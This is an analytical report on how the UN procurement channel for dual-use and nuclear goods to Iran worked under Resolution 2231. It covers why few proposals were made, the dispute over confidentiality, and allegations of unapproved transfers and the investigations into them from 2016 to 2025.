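The UN record supports Albright and Stricker. Natural uranium is on the Part 1 list, and the only Part 1 proposal on record before mid-December 2017 is the one approved a year earlier. The Council had not rejected any proposals when Salehi complained about Britain. Its three rejections came in the second half of 2017, and all concerned dual-use goods. The seller, the Kazakh state uranium company Kazatomprom, also still considered the sale possible. In December 2017 its chairman said that permission was taking longer than planned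 and that the company had extended the contract to 2020, according to IENE's *Kazatomprom to Begin Supplying Uranium to Iran After P5+1 Permission* (2017).

Salehi and the American analysts agree that British opposition stopped the sale or helped to stop it, yet the sale does not appear among the rejections. Albright and Stricker mention at least two other cases in which a government made clear that it would refuse goods sought by Iran's atomic energy organisation. Those requests would not appear in the UN's figures either. The UN's counts of proposals and rejections therefore understate what Iran tried to buy and what other governments refused.

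### How many proposals to expect

Many authorities expected requests to flood the channel, according to the Washington Institute, which does not name them or give their forecasts. Saberi, Iran's representative in the Procurement Working Group, told the June 2017 meeting in Vienna that there had been fewer cases than expected. The group met 25 times between July 2016 and June 2018, with an average of fewer than two new proposals to consider per meeting.

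The number of requests that should have been expected is much harder to estimate. The best baselines would be licences for dual-use exports to Iran from before the UN ban of 2006, or licences for exports to a country with a similar range of industries, but the UN reports contain neither. Licences issued for Iran between 2006 and 2016 would be a poor measure of demand because the ban covered most of those sales. DeLozier and Henderson call the number of requests "suspiciously low" without giving a figure for a normal year.

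Older refusals would offer another comparison. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse to license a listed product, so they had a partial record of what Iranian firms had tried to buy. A year of UN Panel of Experts cases from before the deal turned up only three listed items. Thirteen proposals in half a year is a lot by that rough measure, but the Panel saw only shipments that someone had caught and reported, and most honest buyers would not have tried to buy such items under a ban.

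Six proposals in 17 months looks low, however, for Iran's car industry, which was building more than a million vehicles a year. The comparison is loose, because one proposal might cover a single machine and another a whole production line.

The belief that the channel was underused rests mostly on how much use people had expected. It is probably correct, since Iranian, European and UN officials held it as well as the channel's American critics. But nobody could say whether the shortfall was ten proposals or several hundred, and the size matters for judging the explanations because a few cautious banks might be enough to explain a small shortfall.

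### A slow start

Saberi attributed much of the shortfall to the channel being new. According to VCDNP, he said that serious preparation began only after the deal took effect in January 2016, and that Iran needed time to arrange who would sign the end-use certificates. Companies and banks then had to learn about the channel, and commercial contracts take time to negotiate.

Klemen Polak, the EU official who coordinated the working group, told the same meeting that the necessary forms had been available from the first day. Both men could be right, because a foreign government with the correct form still needed an Iranian signature. According to an early commentary in The Globalist, it may also have been too soon to expect proposals, but nobody outside Tehran seemed to know for certain.

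A slow start fits the 2016 figures well but the later ones less well. Proposals rose from one in the first period to ten in the third, fell to eight, then reached 13, which was still only about two a month. The number of states that had applied barely grew, staying at four from June to December 2017 and reaching five by June 2018.

In *Report of the Facilitator for the implementation of Resolution 2231*, Cardi (2017) told the Council in June 2017 that 16 proposals from four states reflected "growing confidence" in the channel. This was generous, since only one new government applied in the following year, although governments that had used the channel before evidently found it worth using again. Van Oosterom later made it one of his three aims as Facilitator to encourage states to submit proposals.

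### Banks

Global banks were reluctant to handle business with Iran, and a Washington Institute analysis co-written by Katherine Bauer, who had worked at the US Treasury, argues that they were even less likely to finance dual-use goods. Saberi said companies were also unsure about returning to Iran because of "shenanigans, sabotages and actions" by governments and interest groups that still thought in terms of sanctions.

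The Russian uranium sale fits this explanation. Russia supplied the uranium as payment for heavy water, so the exchange did not depend on a bank willing to move money out of Iran. The sale is weak evidence, though, because the nuclear deal limited Iran's stock of heavy water, which gave Iran another reason to send it abroad.

Banks that avoided Iran would have refused payment for ordinary industrial machinery, such as a bottling machine, as readily as for a listed machine tool. If banks were the main obstacle, Iran's imports of ordinary machinery should have stayed low too. If those imports recovered while proposals remained few, something other than banks was holding the proposals back. Neither the Washington Institute nor the UN reports compare these imports with the number of proposals.

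The number of proposals is also a poor measure of banking trouble. A government could apply before the buyer had arranged payment, and a sale that later fell through for lack of a bank would still count as one of the 24 approvals. The Facilitators reported approvals but gave no figures for deliveries.

According to the Washington Institute, Iranian firms found foreign banks and suppliers hard to reach even under the deal, so they kept the networks they had built to evade sanctions, which in turn deterred the banks and suppliers. If this is right, a bank's refusal might have led a firm to buy the goods secretly as easily as to give up the purchase.

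### A smaller nuclear programme, much of it exempt

DeLozier and Henderson found that only one or two of the 37 proposals were for Iran's declared nuclear programme. They acknowledged that the deal had shrunk the programme and that some work at Fordow and Arak was exempt from approval, but they thought it far-fetched that Iran had needed so few components. They argued that routine maintenance alone should have produced more requests.

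The exempt trade was larger than this suggests. Governments sent the Council three notifications by the end of 2016, six in the first half of 2017, five in the second half and 12 in the first half of 2018, according to Cardi, the United Nations and van Oosterom. At least 15 of these 26 notifications concerned fuel, equipment and technology for light-water reactors. So foreign suppliers were doing regular business with the nuclear programme, and most of it needed only a notification.

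Centrifuge maintenance is also a weaker argument than it looks, because Iran had a large supply of spares at home. It was running no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model and had moved the excess machines into storage under IAEA monitoring. The deal let it use stored centrifuges to replace broken ones.

The exemptions and the smaller programme therefore largely explain why so few proposals were for nuclear use. They cannot explain why so few came from car plants, oil companies and other civilian buyers, which had no such exemption and accounted for nearly all the proposals. They are also irrelevant to any secret nuclear work, because its buyers would have been very unlikely to apply.

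### Doing without listed goods

Saberi's last reason was that demand from Iranian industry was lower than expected. He said that after years of sanctions, manufacturers had learned to make the technology themselves or had changed their production lines to avoid needing the banned goods. They would need time to trust the channel before planning around foreign supplies again, he said.

DeLozier and Henderson suggested that Iran might be buying goods just below the thresholds at which the channel's rules applied, which they called an effective if slightly inefficient strategy. Such a purchase could be made for ordinary commercial reasons or to avoid scrutiny. A car-parts maker might choose a milling machine slightly too imprecise for the list because it is good enough and comes without seven weeks of review, while a buyer for a secret workshop might choose the same one because nobody in Vienna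 would see the order.

There is good reason to think that such purchases were common, since they made up most of the Panel's cases before the deal. Exporting states were supposed to send the risky ones to the Council. Yet the Facilitators and Albright and Stricker describe at least 36 of the 37 proposals as being for listed goods. (The UN's account of the exhibition loan of April 2016 does not mention a list.)

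In two and a half years, governments sent the Council at most one unlisted product for approval. They may have blocked the risky ones themselves, or they may rarely have considered whether an unlisted product needed approval. Lincy and Mostatabi wanted the Facilitator to publish a list of sensitive goods that Iran had sought in the past, including ones just under the thresholds. This suggests they thought many governments did not know what to look for.

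### Exporters who did not know, or did not want to wait

Erik Marzolf of the UN Secretariat told the Vienna meeting that reviews took between 42 and 58 calendar days in the first year and a half. The average rose from 47 days in that period to just under 51 by June 2018. Even the quickest review took most of the time allowed under the rules.

A seven-week wait is tolerable for a machine tool that takes months to build, but a bigger problem for an exhibition with a fixed date. The government that submitted the first proposal withdrew it after 36 days, less time than any of the reviews Marzolf described took. The government may have run out of time, but nobody has published the reason.

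Some governments may also have worried about being refused. A participant at the Vienna meeting gave an assurance that a state would not be blacklisted if its proposal failed and could submit a corrected one.

Other exporters may never have heard of the channel. The Washington Institute thought this most likely in countries with less-developed export controls. EU and UN officials took the problem seriously, and facilitators held open briefings in March 2016 and July 2017. The Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) gave governments practical advice. Britain published its own guide, *Exporting to Iran through the Procurement Channel*, which told firms that even temporary exports were covered. Cardi reported more than 250,000 views of the UN's web pages on the resolution by December 2017, though that figure doesn't show how many visitors were potential exporters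 to Iran.

Germany, which has an experienced licensing office, sent most of the proposals, and almost every other country sent none. This is what one would expect if ignorance of the rules kept proposals down elsewhere. But Germany also makes many of the machine tools that Iranian factories want, so it would probably have sent the most even if every exporter had known the rules.

A firm that has never heard of the channel may ship a listed machine to Iran without approval, whereas a firm that avoids Iran because of the delay sells nothing there. Officials tended to present ignorance as an innocent explanation for the few requests, but it means only that firms did not intend to evade the rules. If ignorance was widespread, listed goods were probably reaching Iran outside the channel, even without any Iranian plot.

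### No proposals from China

China had sent no proposals by March 2018, according to Albright and Stricker (2018) in *Iran Nuclear Deal Procurement Channel Update*. They took this as a sign that Iran might be bypassing the channel. Iran's civilian industries had often imported dual-use goods, they argued, and China had long been a route for illicit supplies to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. They concluded that some listed goods were probably still moving from China to Iran, and doing so without approval, since China had proposed no sales.

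The argument holds only if China was still selling Iran listed goods, and the lack of proposals cannot show that it was. Chinese firms could have been selling machines below the thresholds. DeLozier and Henderson point out that China's main nuclear project in Iran, the redesign of the Arak reactor, needed only notification, though this would not explain the lack of proposals for sales to car plants or oil companies.

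China was also one of many governments that had not applied. Only five had done so by June 2018, so at least 43 of the 48 in the Nuclear Suppliers Group had not, including most European governments. Albright and Stricker reported no evidence of banned sales from Europe, the United States or Japan. A country's lack of proposals therefore does little to show that it allowed banned sales.

China differs in its history as a supplier and, in Albright and Stricker's view, its lax enforcement of export controls. These are fair grounds for suspicion, and for their advice that China should tell its manufacturers and distributors about the rules while the United States and its allies watched the trade more closely. Distributors matter because a listed machine made in Germany or Japan might pass through a Chinese trading company whose staff had never seen its export classification. Albright and Stricker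 wrote only that Chinese firms "may be" selling outside the channel, and had not shown that any were.

There was little direct evidence of unapproved sales at first. As of June 2017, the United Nations had received no reports of nuclear-related transfers that broke the rules. In April 2018, the United Arab Emirates and the United States reported several, which showed that at least some listed goods were moving without approval, but not how many.

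EU and UN officials promised more outreach. The EU called the unapproved exports "regrettable" and said it would make the channel better known to countries and potential exporters. Lincy and Mostatabi supported this but thought governments also needed to learn to recognise attempts to avoid the channel. Iran's ambassador to the UN wrote on 1 June 2018 that exporting states were responsible for seeking approval, and urged the Secretariat to deal with the lack of awareness in some countries. The Washington Institute, which thought Iran should have refused unapproved goods, called this brazen, though Iran was right that some governments did not know the rules.

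### What the totals leave open

A car-parts maker in Tabriz might have applied for no listed machines in 2017 for several reasons. Its bank may have refused to transfer the money, or it may have adapted its production line years earlier. It may have bought a machine just under the threshold, or a five-axis machine from a trader in Dubai who asked no questions. None of these would add to the UN's count of requests, so the count cannot show which was typical.

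Formal rejections do not explain the low number of requests, because there were only three, although the Kazakh case shows that an expected refusal could stop a government from applying. The work of setting up the channel also does not explain why only five governments had used it after two years.

Trade statistics would only roughly separate lost sales from sales that took another route, because customs categories are broader than the entries on the control lists. A machine tool that needed approval can fall under the same code as one that did not. Factory visits would have been a better test, because an inspector could have compared the machines there with the ones the buyer had applied for, but Albright and Stricker knew of no such visits.

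The governments in the working group could have explained why the channel received so few requests better than any outside analyst. They had the buyers' names, their own records of refused licences and whatever their intelligence services had learned. Analysts outside the group had only a few totals every six months.

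## What was kept secret, and the dispute over it

Outsiders learned how many proposals governments sent but rarely what was in them, because the nuclear deal put the channel under the UN's confidentiality rules. Under EEAS's *JCPOA Annex IV*, the Joint Commission could publish its general work, but the UN's rules governed the Procurement Working Group. On the day the channel opened, the UN Security Council told its members to treat any document the Council created, received or sent under the channel's procedures as confidential.

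### The confidentiality rules

The first Facilitator, Oyarzun Marchesi (2016), wrote in *Six-month report of the Facilitator* that he and the Secretariat handled proposals for sales to Iran under the UN's general rules for sensitive papers. Under the UN's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling* (2007), openness is the default, and staff should classify a document only if its release could do harm. The permitted grounds include commercial information that could hurt a company, risks to a country's security, and an understanding with the sender that the document would stay private. A proposal to sell Iran a machine tool could meet all three.

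UN staff keep classified papers locked up and register who may see them. The archives automatically release papers marked "confidential" after 20 years, so the first proposals could become public in 2036 if they carry that label, though the UN may first consult the governments that sent them. "Strictly confidential" papers are not released automatically. Officials review them after 20 years and can keep them closed for another five years at a time. Oyarzun Marchesi did not disclose which label the proposals carried.

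The working group also had its own confidentiality statement, which the JCPOA Joint Commission ordered published in January 2016. In it, each government promised to guard the information in proposals, with physical security where appropriate, and not to take commercial advantage of it. The coordinator would stamp the papers "PWG in Confidence".

That last promise addressed possible conflicts of interest within the group, since some of the governments reading the German firm's proposal for Tabriz had their own machine-tool makers that might want the same customer.

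The statement covers only the information in proposals. It does not mention votes, reasons for refusal or the results of checks after delivery, although the Council's broader rule covered any document on these subjects that passed through New York.

When a government rejected a proposal, the coordinator collected any comments and questions from the reviewers and sent them through the Council to the applicant government. An applicant such as Germany might therefore learn why its sale had failed, but the public would not. The rule that let objectors protect confidential information does not mention intelligence, but intelligence about a buyer is the most obvious thing they would want to protect.

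### What the six-monthly reports contain

The working procedures called for the coordinator to list individual proposals every six months, not just give totals. The list was to cover all proposals received in that period and any older ones still pending. For each, it was to give the recommendation and show whether the Joint Commission had reviewed it, or how far a pending proposal had progressed. Other issues could go into the report only by consensus, so any government in the group, including Iran's, could keep them out.

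In five paragraphs, the published report of June 2017 records that the working group had met seven times, once with the IAEA present, and gives totals for the proposals, the states behind them and the outcomes (Joint Commission, 2017). It does not list which states had applied, what they wanted to sell, or who the sellers, buyers and end users were. It also has no information on whether anyone had checked the goods after delivery.

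A full list could have left out the goods and the companies, because the procedures did not require them. But the UN gave each proposal a reference number, which would have let readers follow a pending proposal from one report to the next. The list would also have shown whether governments ever used their right to request a review after a refusal. *Fourth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Cardi, 2017) reports three refusals but gives no reasons for them and no information about reviews. The coordinator may have given the Council a fuller list in private.

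The Facilitators sometimes published more than the Joint Commission did. In December 2016, the Joint Commission (2016) gave only totals for the period's five proposals. Three weeks later, *Second six-month report of the Facilitator* (Cardi, 2017) gave the date each of the five arrived, the control list it fell under and, for the three approved, the date of the Council's decision. It also gave the list entries for three transfers that needed only notification.

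Later Facilitators did not always give this much detail. Cardi's report of December 2017 still said that all eight new proposals were for goods on the Part 2 list. A year later, van Oosterom (2018), in *Sixth six-month report of the Facilitator*, said only that five new proposals were for goods on Part 1 or Part 2. Byrne Nason (2021), in *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator*, again specified the list, for a single proposal. Van Oosterom also reported that in six months he exchanged 88 official communications with governments and the coordinator, and Council members circulated 50 notes. These covered missiles and arms as well as procurement, and the procurement papers were confidential.

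The Joint Commission's nineteenth report (2025), issued in May 2025, is longer than the one from 2017 but contains less about trade. The working group had met five times since early December, bringing its total to 99 meetings, and had no proposals under review. The report refers to "practical measures" to keep the channel stable, which the group had discussed since January 2019, but does not describe them or the discussions at the five meetings. It gives no running total of proposals and no results of end-use checks on any of the sales approved since 2016. It ends with a reminder that proposals are confidential.

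The working group may have had few results from end-use checks to withhold, so secrecy may not be the main reason for the silence about them. Bauer and Clawson (2017) pointed out in *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal* that exporting states had no duty to report regularly to the group on any checks they made.

### The release of December 2016

The Joint Commission's other decisions caused a bigger dispute. In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright and Stricker's research group, revealed that the commission had quietly exempted Iran from some of the deal's limits. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran’s Nuclear Veil*, one decision excluded the low-enriched uranium in certain waste from the 300 kg limit. Another let Iran keep using 19 oversized hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive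 material. A third let Iran store heavy water above its limit in Oman while keeping control of it. A US State Department spokesman declined to discuss these decisions because the commission's work was confidential.

On 23 December the IAEA published eight of the commission's documents. It had received them two days earlier, sent on behalf of Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief and the commission's coordinator. Her office described them as clarifications and did not explain the timing, according to VOA (2016). Global News called the release unusual and said it was meant to support the governments' view that Iran was not getting around its limit on enriched uranium. Iran evidently did not object, since its foreign ministry posted seven documents on its own website the same day, according to IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016).

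Albright welcomed the release as a step towards openness. In a Weekly Standard article that Human Rights Voices reposted, he said he believed the Obama administration would have kept the decisions secret if his institute had not published them first.

Four of the documents set out concessions to Iran, according to Bauer and Clawson, and most of the released material was about procurement. Much of the procurement material was already public. Oyarzun Marchesi had reported in July that the application form, the end-use certificate, the guidance and the confidentiality statement were on the UN's website. The new part was probably the working group's internal procedures, since the Joint Commission had left them off its January list of papers to publish. These procedures set out the voting steps, meetings every three weeks and the rule that the coordinator should list every proposal.

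The release therefore showed outsiders how the group was supposed to decide and report, but it revealed no purchases. It could not have, because all eight documents dated from before the channel opened, apart from later updates to the procurement papers.

### Whether outsiders could judge the channel

Bauer and Clawson's own article shows how little information outsiders had. On 10 January 2017 the two specialists wrote, citing press reports, that the Joint Commission was about to approve Iran's purchase of 130 tons of Russian uranium. The Council had almost certainly approved it nearly two weeks earlier, on 28 December, but Cardi's report giving that date did not appear until 18 January.

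Bauer and Clawson argued that outsiders could not tell whether the channel worked. The UN Secretary-General had written that he knew of no nuclear sales that broke the rules, but they thought this hard to assess without knowing what anyone had done to find such sales. They also knew of no system for tracking the applications that national licensing offices had refused, or for passing those refusals on to countries with weaker controls. Even their figure of 13 working group meetings in 2016 came from private contacts.

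The Wisconsin Project similarly complained that the public knew nothing about the goods, the end users or the Council's criteria for decisions. It thought the Obama administration had accepted so much secrecy to keep attention away from the deal's flaws, but offered no direct evidence of that motive. A simpler explanation for the secrecy about procurement is that proposals contained other people's business secrets. That does not explain the secrecy about the exemptions, which concerned limits on Iran's nuclear programme and had little to do with any exporter's trade.

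It proposed that the Joint Commission publish its recommendations and that the Council publish its decisions. It argued that neither step required renegotiating the deal, because the commission could change its own procedures. This was right for the exemptions, but the commission alone could not have ended the procurement channel's secrecy, because the Council had its own confidentiality rule.

Bauer and Clawson suggested that Washington take a tougher approach and block decisions by the commission until it disclosed more. In the procurement channel, this would have meant refusing sales that nobody found suspicious in order to force more disclosure. Iran could reasonably have called that a breach of the deal.

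According to VCDNP, Polak, the working group's coordinator, defended confidentiality at the June 2017 meeting in Vienna, saying that transparency had to be balanced against the commercial sensitivity of the information governments submitted. He cited the six-monthly reports as evidence of transparency.

A stronger version of this argument is that exporters would not have applied at all without secrecy. VCDNP's account does not attribute that claim to Polak, but it is plausible. A firm making a lawful sale might still have lost its bank or an American customer if it had appeared on a UN list of suppliers to Iran. It could have avoided that risk by turning down the order or, if less scrupulous, by shipping the goods without telling its government. Few governments applied, and Germany sent most of the early proposals, so losing even a few German exporters would have noticeably reduced the number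 of proposals.

This is a good argument for withholding names, prices and technical details, but a weaker one for hiding every reason for refusal. Iran's representative already saw which governments had objected to which buyer, so secrecy did not keep the objections from the government they most concerned. Publishing the names of rejected buyers could still have harmed them by marking them as suspect on evidence they had no chance to answer. But giving a short reason without a name, such as "incomplete application" or "doubts about the end user", would have been much less risky.

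There is some evidence that limited disclosure did not deter exporters. By August 2017 Albright and Stricker had published the industries and many of the goods involved in the first 16 proposals. Governments kept applying, and the number of proposals reached a new high in the half-year to June 2018. This does not show what would have happened if the UN had named companies, which is far more sensitive than naming industries.

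### What the UN could have published

Cardi's reports show that the UN could publish totals for each control list. It could also have published totals for broad types of goods, such as machine tools or materials, and for refusals by type of reason. The most useful figures would have been the number of end-use checks governments had carried out and the number that had found a problem. These would have shown whether anyone ever visited the factories, without identifying a buyer or a seller. But governments would first have had to report their checks to the working group.

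The small number of proposals made even totals revealing. Cardi's January 2017 report counted only one Part 1 proposal, which was easy to recognise as the Russian uranium. An entry for one five-axis milling machine from Germany for a car plant might have identified the seller to anyone in the trade. Publishing running totals a year late would have reduced this risk. The UN's rules allowed such a compromise. They let officials set an earlier date or event for releasing a document, and ask them to indicate when only a small part of it is sensitive.

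Some export-control authorities do publish this kind of information. Britain issues quarterly statistics on its export licences, including refusals, by destination and type of goods. The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 requires a public annual report on licences and refusals, with allowance for commercial secrets. These authorities handle thousands of applications, so a single sale is much harder to identify in their totals. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's practice is closer to the channel's, because its members share their refusals with one another in confidence.

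Before 2016 the UN's Panel of Experts had published far more, including the names of some companies and the specifications of seized goods. The Panel was describing suspected violations, and the participants had a weaker claim to privacy than a firm that had asked for permission. As a result, the UN gave the public more detail about the frequency converter that customs officers impounded in Dubai than about any machine tool the Council approved.

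## Purchases outside the channel: the allegations and who could investigate them, 2016 to 2025

As of December 2017, about two years after the channel opened, the United Nations had received no reports of nuclear or dual-use sales to Iran that bypassed the channel. The first came on 19 April 2018, when the United Arab Emirates told the UN Secretariat that it had seized four shipments of dual-use goods on their way to Iran. Eight days later the United States reported two more kinds of goods, which it said had reached Iran without approval.

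The Secretariat asked the countries that had made or re-exported the goods for an explanation. The Secretary-General, who reported to the Council on Resolution 2231 every six months, published the countries' answers over the following year. Most of the answers contradicted the allegations, though some were less conclusive than they looked.

### Six accusations

In June 2018 the Secretary-General told the UN Security Council that the United Arab Emirates had seized 40 cylindrical segments of tungsten, ten capacitors, a mass spectrometer and a titanium rod. The seizures took place in May 2016 and in April, July and December 2017. Emirati officials judged from the declared specifications or from specialised tests that all the items met the criteria of the Part 2 list.

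The American accusation concerned carbon fibre and aluminium alloys, which the United States also considered to be listed items. In October 2018 it added that the carbon fibre had gone to Iran in 2017, and at least 50 tonnes of aluminium alloys in 2016 and 2017, according to the United Nations' *Sixth report of the Secretary-General on the implementation of Security Council resolution* (2018).

Lincy and Mostatabi explained why such goods were worrying. Carbon fibre and aluminium can be used to make centrifuge rotors. Capacitors can help detonate a nuclear weapon, though mining companies use them too. Tungsten withstands very high temperatures and has uses in nuclear explosives, plutonium processing and missiles. Titanium rods can be used in reactors. The risk from each item depends on its exact specification.

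The spectrometer probably had the widest range of innocent uses. It turns a sample into a very hot, electrically charged gas and sorts the atoms by mass. The same instrument can measure uranium enrichment for a nuclear laboratory or detect lead for a water company. The Part 2 list covers instruments that can tell apart atoms as heavy as uranium's, which includes many ordinary models.

The Emirates reported its first seizure almost two years after making it, and both governments came forward in the weeks before the United States left the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. They may have wanted to strengthen the case against the deal, but whatever their motives, the country that made a capacitor could check its voltage.

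### The suppliers' answers

By December 2018, two manufacturing countries had contradicted the Emirates. One said that the tungsten segments did not exceed the list's threshold of 90% tungsten by weight. The other said that the capacitors' voltage was too low for the list, which has two entries for capacitors, the lower starting at 750 volts.

The country that made the spectrometer agreed that it was a listed item and said its internal review was continuing. In June 2019, the Secretary-General told the UN Security Council that the country was still investigating. He gave the Council no further news of the investigation that December.

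The case of the titanium rod also remained unresolved. Its country of manufacture confirmed that an Iranian company had been due to receive it. The exporter considered the rod unlisted, but the government said it could not agree without physically examining it. The list covers solid titanium cylinders wider than 75 mm if the alloy can reach a tensile strength of 900 megapascals. The width is easy to measure, but the strength depends on the alloy and how the mill treated it.

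The American accusations also went largely unconfirmed. The country that made the carbon fibre said the fibre was not on the list. The country that made the aluminium said its companies had not sent any to Iran, which left open whether somebody else had. The country that had reportedly re-exported the metal acknowledged some aluminium exports to Iran before May 2017 but had "no indication" that they met the criteria.

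That last answer is the weakest because the Secretary-General published neither the grade nor the shape of the metal, and a government would need both to classify a shipment. The list covers aluminium alloys only if they can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals and are in tubes or solid cylinders wider than 75 mm. The Secretary-General also did not report that anyone had tested the metal, and the United States published no specification that outsiders could compare with the list.

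The answers on tungsten, capacitors and carbon fibre were also incomplete. The three governments said the goods had not needed approval because they did not meet the list's criteria, but unlisted goods also needed approval if the exporting state judged that they could aid banned nuclear work. This mattered most for the carbon fibre, because a grade just below the threshold might still be useful in a centrifuge. The Secretary-General's reports do not show that the government concerned had considered the buyer or the intended use.

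The table sets out these six cases, along with two that involved goods with possible missile uses.

| Goods | Date | Source of the report | On the nuclear dual-use list? | Reached Iran? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tungsten segments | Seized 2016–17 | Emirates | No, according to the manufacturing country | No |
| 10 capacitors | Seized 2016–17 | Emirates | No, according to the manufacturing country | No |
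| Mass spectrometer | Seized 2016–17 | Emirates | Yes, according to both countries | No |
| Titanium rod | Seized 2016–17 | Emirates | Unresolved | No |
| Carbon fibre | Shipped 2017 | United States | No, according to the manufacturing country | Yes, according to the United States |
| Aluminium alloys, at least 50 tonnes | Shipped 2016–17 | United States | Disputed | Yes, according to the United States |
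| Rocket-fuel ingredient | Shipped July and August 2017 | United States | Missile rules applied | Yes, according to the United States |
| Seals and packing rings | Media reports, August 2018 | News media | Reported for possible missile uses | Seized, then licensed for export |

The spectrometer is therefore the only item that both the accuser and the country of manufacture considered listed, and it never reached Iran. The Washington Institute's *In the Scramble to Save the Iran Deal, Don’t Forget Procurement* wrongly says that Iran had received the goods in the four Emirati cases, when the Emirates had stopped all four shipments.

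### Goods for missiles and drones

Missile goods fell outside the procurement channel. Annex B required the Council's approval for them too, but under a separate paragraph and without a review by the working group in Vienna. No government had applied under that paragraph by June 2018, and only one had by December 2019. Iran's ambassador complained that political motives had prevented the Council from setting up a working procedure for these decisions.

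In October 2019 the United States said that a research organisation of the Revolutionary Guards had received two shipments of hydroxyl-terminated polybutadiene in July and August 2017. This rubbery material binds solid rocket fuel and is also used in adhesives and sealants. The Secretariat was still examining the information in December 2019. If the accusation was correct, the shipments were a serious breach of the missile rules, but they are not evidence that Iran was secretly buying for its nuclear programme.

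In August 2018, the press reported that customs officers at London's Heathrow airport had stopped goods with possible missile uses on their way to Iran. The Secretariat asked Britain about the case. Britain replied that customs had seized seal kits, packing rings and similar parts because the exporter had no valid licence, but that the exporter had later applied for one and received it.

Goods below the thresholds could still end up in weapons. In 2019 attackers fired cruise missiles at Saudi oil facilities and an airport, and the Secretariat traced two fuel-pressure sensors in the wreckage to their manufacturer. In June 2020 the Secretary-General told the UN Security Council that the manufacturer said it had exported the sensors to its distributor in Iran in March 2018. Iran replied that the part was not a dual-use item that its government had to monitor. There was no sign that a smuggling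 network was involved in the sale.

### German intelligence and American courts

The domestic intelligence services of Germany's states also warned that Iranian buyers were trying to obtain German technology by indirect means, and Lincy and Mostatabi summarise findings from two of them. In June 2018 the service in Baden-Württemberg, a centre of German engineering, reported that Iran was seeking software, vacuum and control technology, measuring devices, and electrical equipment with missile uses. It said Iran set up front companies to buy sensitive goods and then moved the goods through China, Malaysia, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. In a 2017 report, the service in Hesse described how Iran used academics and research exchanges to obtain sensitive technical information.

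These findings show that the old methods were still in use after the deal. They are much weaker evidence of nuclear breaches, because Lincy and Mostatabi's summary gives no number of purchases and identifies no listed nuclear item that reached Iran. Vacuum equipment is useful to centrifuge plants, but also to missile makers and many ordinary factories. Customs officers would also have found it very hard to detect knowledge passed on at a university.

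Lincy and Mostatabi recommend US export prosecutions and Treasury sanctions listings as further sources on how Iranian buyers work. In a prosecution, a court tests the evidence. But US law bans nearly all American exports to Iran, so a prosecutor can win a conviction over an unlisted pump without showing that the sale needed the Security Council's approval. Cases can also take years to reach court, so a 2017 verdict may concern a sale made before the channel opened. The Treasury can list a company without a trial. Both sources are therefore better for learning about routes and methods than for counting breaches of Resolution 2231.

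### Questions for the seller

After the Panel of Experts was disbanded, a small team in the UN Secretariat handled suspected cases and depended heavily on governments. It usually learned of a nuclear case from a government's report, then wrote to the countries that had made or re-exported the goods and waited for their replies. The Secretary-General included any replies in his next report, which the Council's members discussed.

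The Washington Institute objected that neither the UN nor the working group in Vienna verified the specifications given by the manufacturing country, and that the supplier had to explain a suspicious sale but the buyer did not. It argued that Iran could therefore buy outside the channel "with little fear of consequence". It suggested that governments might have been unwilling to let an international body intrude on their sovereignty.

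Starting with the supplier made sense because its government could obtain the product's specifications and the export records, and Resolution 2231 made the exporting state responsible for seeking approval. But a government that found a breach would be admitting that its own controls had failed, which gave it a reason to accept its exporter's account. Even so, one government confirmed that the spectrometer was listed, though this was awkward for it, and the government responsible for the titanium rod would not endorse its exporter's opinion without seeing the rod.

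The bigger weakness was that the published inquiries did not extend beyond the supplier. The Secretary-General did not name an Iranian buyer for any of the six nuclear-related items or say what the goods were for. In its published response in June 2018, Iran said that exporting states had to seek approval. The spectrometer needed approval whether it was going to a hospital or a centrifuge workshop, but the missing application would have mattered more if it was going to the workshop.

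The Secretariat could do much more when it had the items themselves to examine. Its staff travelled to Riyadh, Abu Dhabi and Washington to inspect missiles, drones and other weapons. After the United States seized a cargo of arms in February 2020, the Secretariat used the serial numbers on 15 weapon sights to confirm that the manufacturing country had delivered the sights to Iran between February 2016 and April 2018. That country also said that the purchasing organisation of Iran's defence ministry had imported some of them.

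In July 2018, Lincy and Mostatabi saw no sign that the UN had asked to examine the goods held by the Emirates. They wanted UN experts to inspect seized items and publicly confirm their specifications. The Secretary-General's next two reports describe letters from governments about those goods but no inspection by his staff. A laboratory test would probably have settled the status of the titanium rod, and perhaps the disagreement over the tungsten.

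### The dispute of 2022

Even this limited role came into question in October 2022, when Ukraine accused Iran of sending drones to Russia. In a letter of 17 October, Ukraine said that the transfers had taken place in late August and had violated the part of Annex B on missiles and related technology. It invited UN experts to inspect drones it had recovered. Iran denied the accusation two days later.

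Ireland's ambassador, then the Facilitator, recorded the argument that followed (Mythen, 2022, *Letter dated 12 December 2022 from the Security Council Facilitator*). On 21 October the United States asked the Secretariat's monitoring team for a "technical and impartial investigation" of the drones. Russia replied the same day that the Council had never given the Secretariat a mandate to investigate under Resolution 2231. It also accused Western governments of violating Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. Iran said an investigation would be illegal and its findings "null and void".

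Russia and Iran had a serious legal argument that the Secretariat could not investigate without a new Council decision. The Council had given the Panel of Experts an express mandate to investigate, then let that mandate lapse as part of the 2015 deal. If the Secretariat could do the same work anyway, ending the Panel would have had little effect. Russia also had an interest in the outcome, since it was accused of receiving the drones.

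Britain, France and Germany replied in December that the Secretariat played a vital role in assessing such evidence independently, and that Ukraine had formally invited it. The Secretariat had done similar work before. It had examined missile wreckage in Saudi Arabia since at least 2018, and in June 2020 the Secretary-General published its conclusion that cruise missiles and drones used in the attacks there were of Iranian origin. Article 100 does not obviously forbid UN staff to examine evidence by invitation, as long as they decide for themselves what to examine and what to conclude.

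Much depended on what counted as an investigation. The Secretary-General had to report on how states were carrying out the resolution, which would be hard to do well if his staff could not check what governments told them. But checking can range from reading a serial number to reconstructing an entire smuggling network, and only the second clearly resembles the Panel's work. Russia objected to all such checking, arguing that the Secretariat could not conduct an investigation or "in any other form engage in" one.

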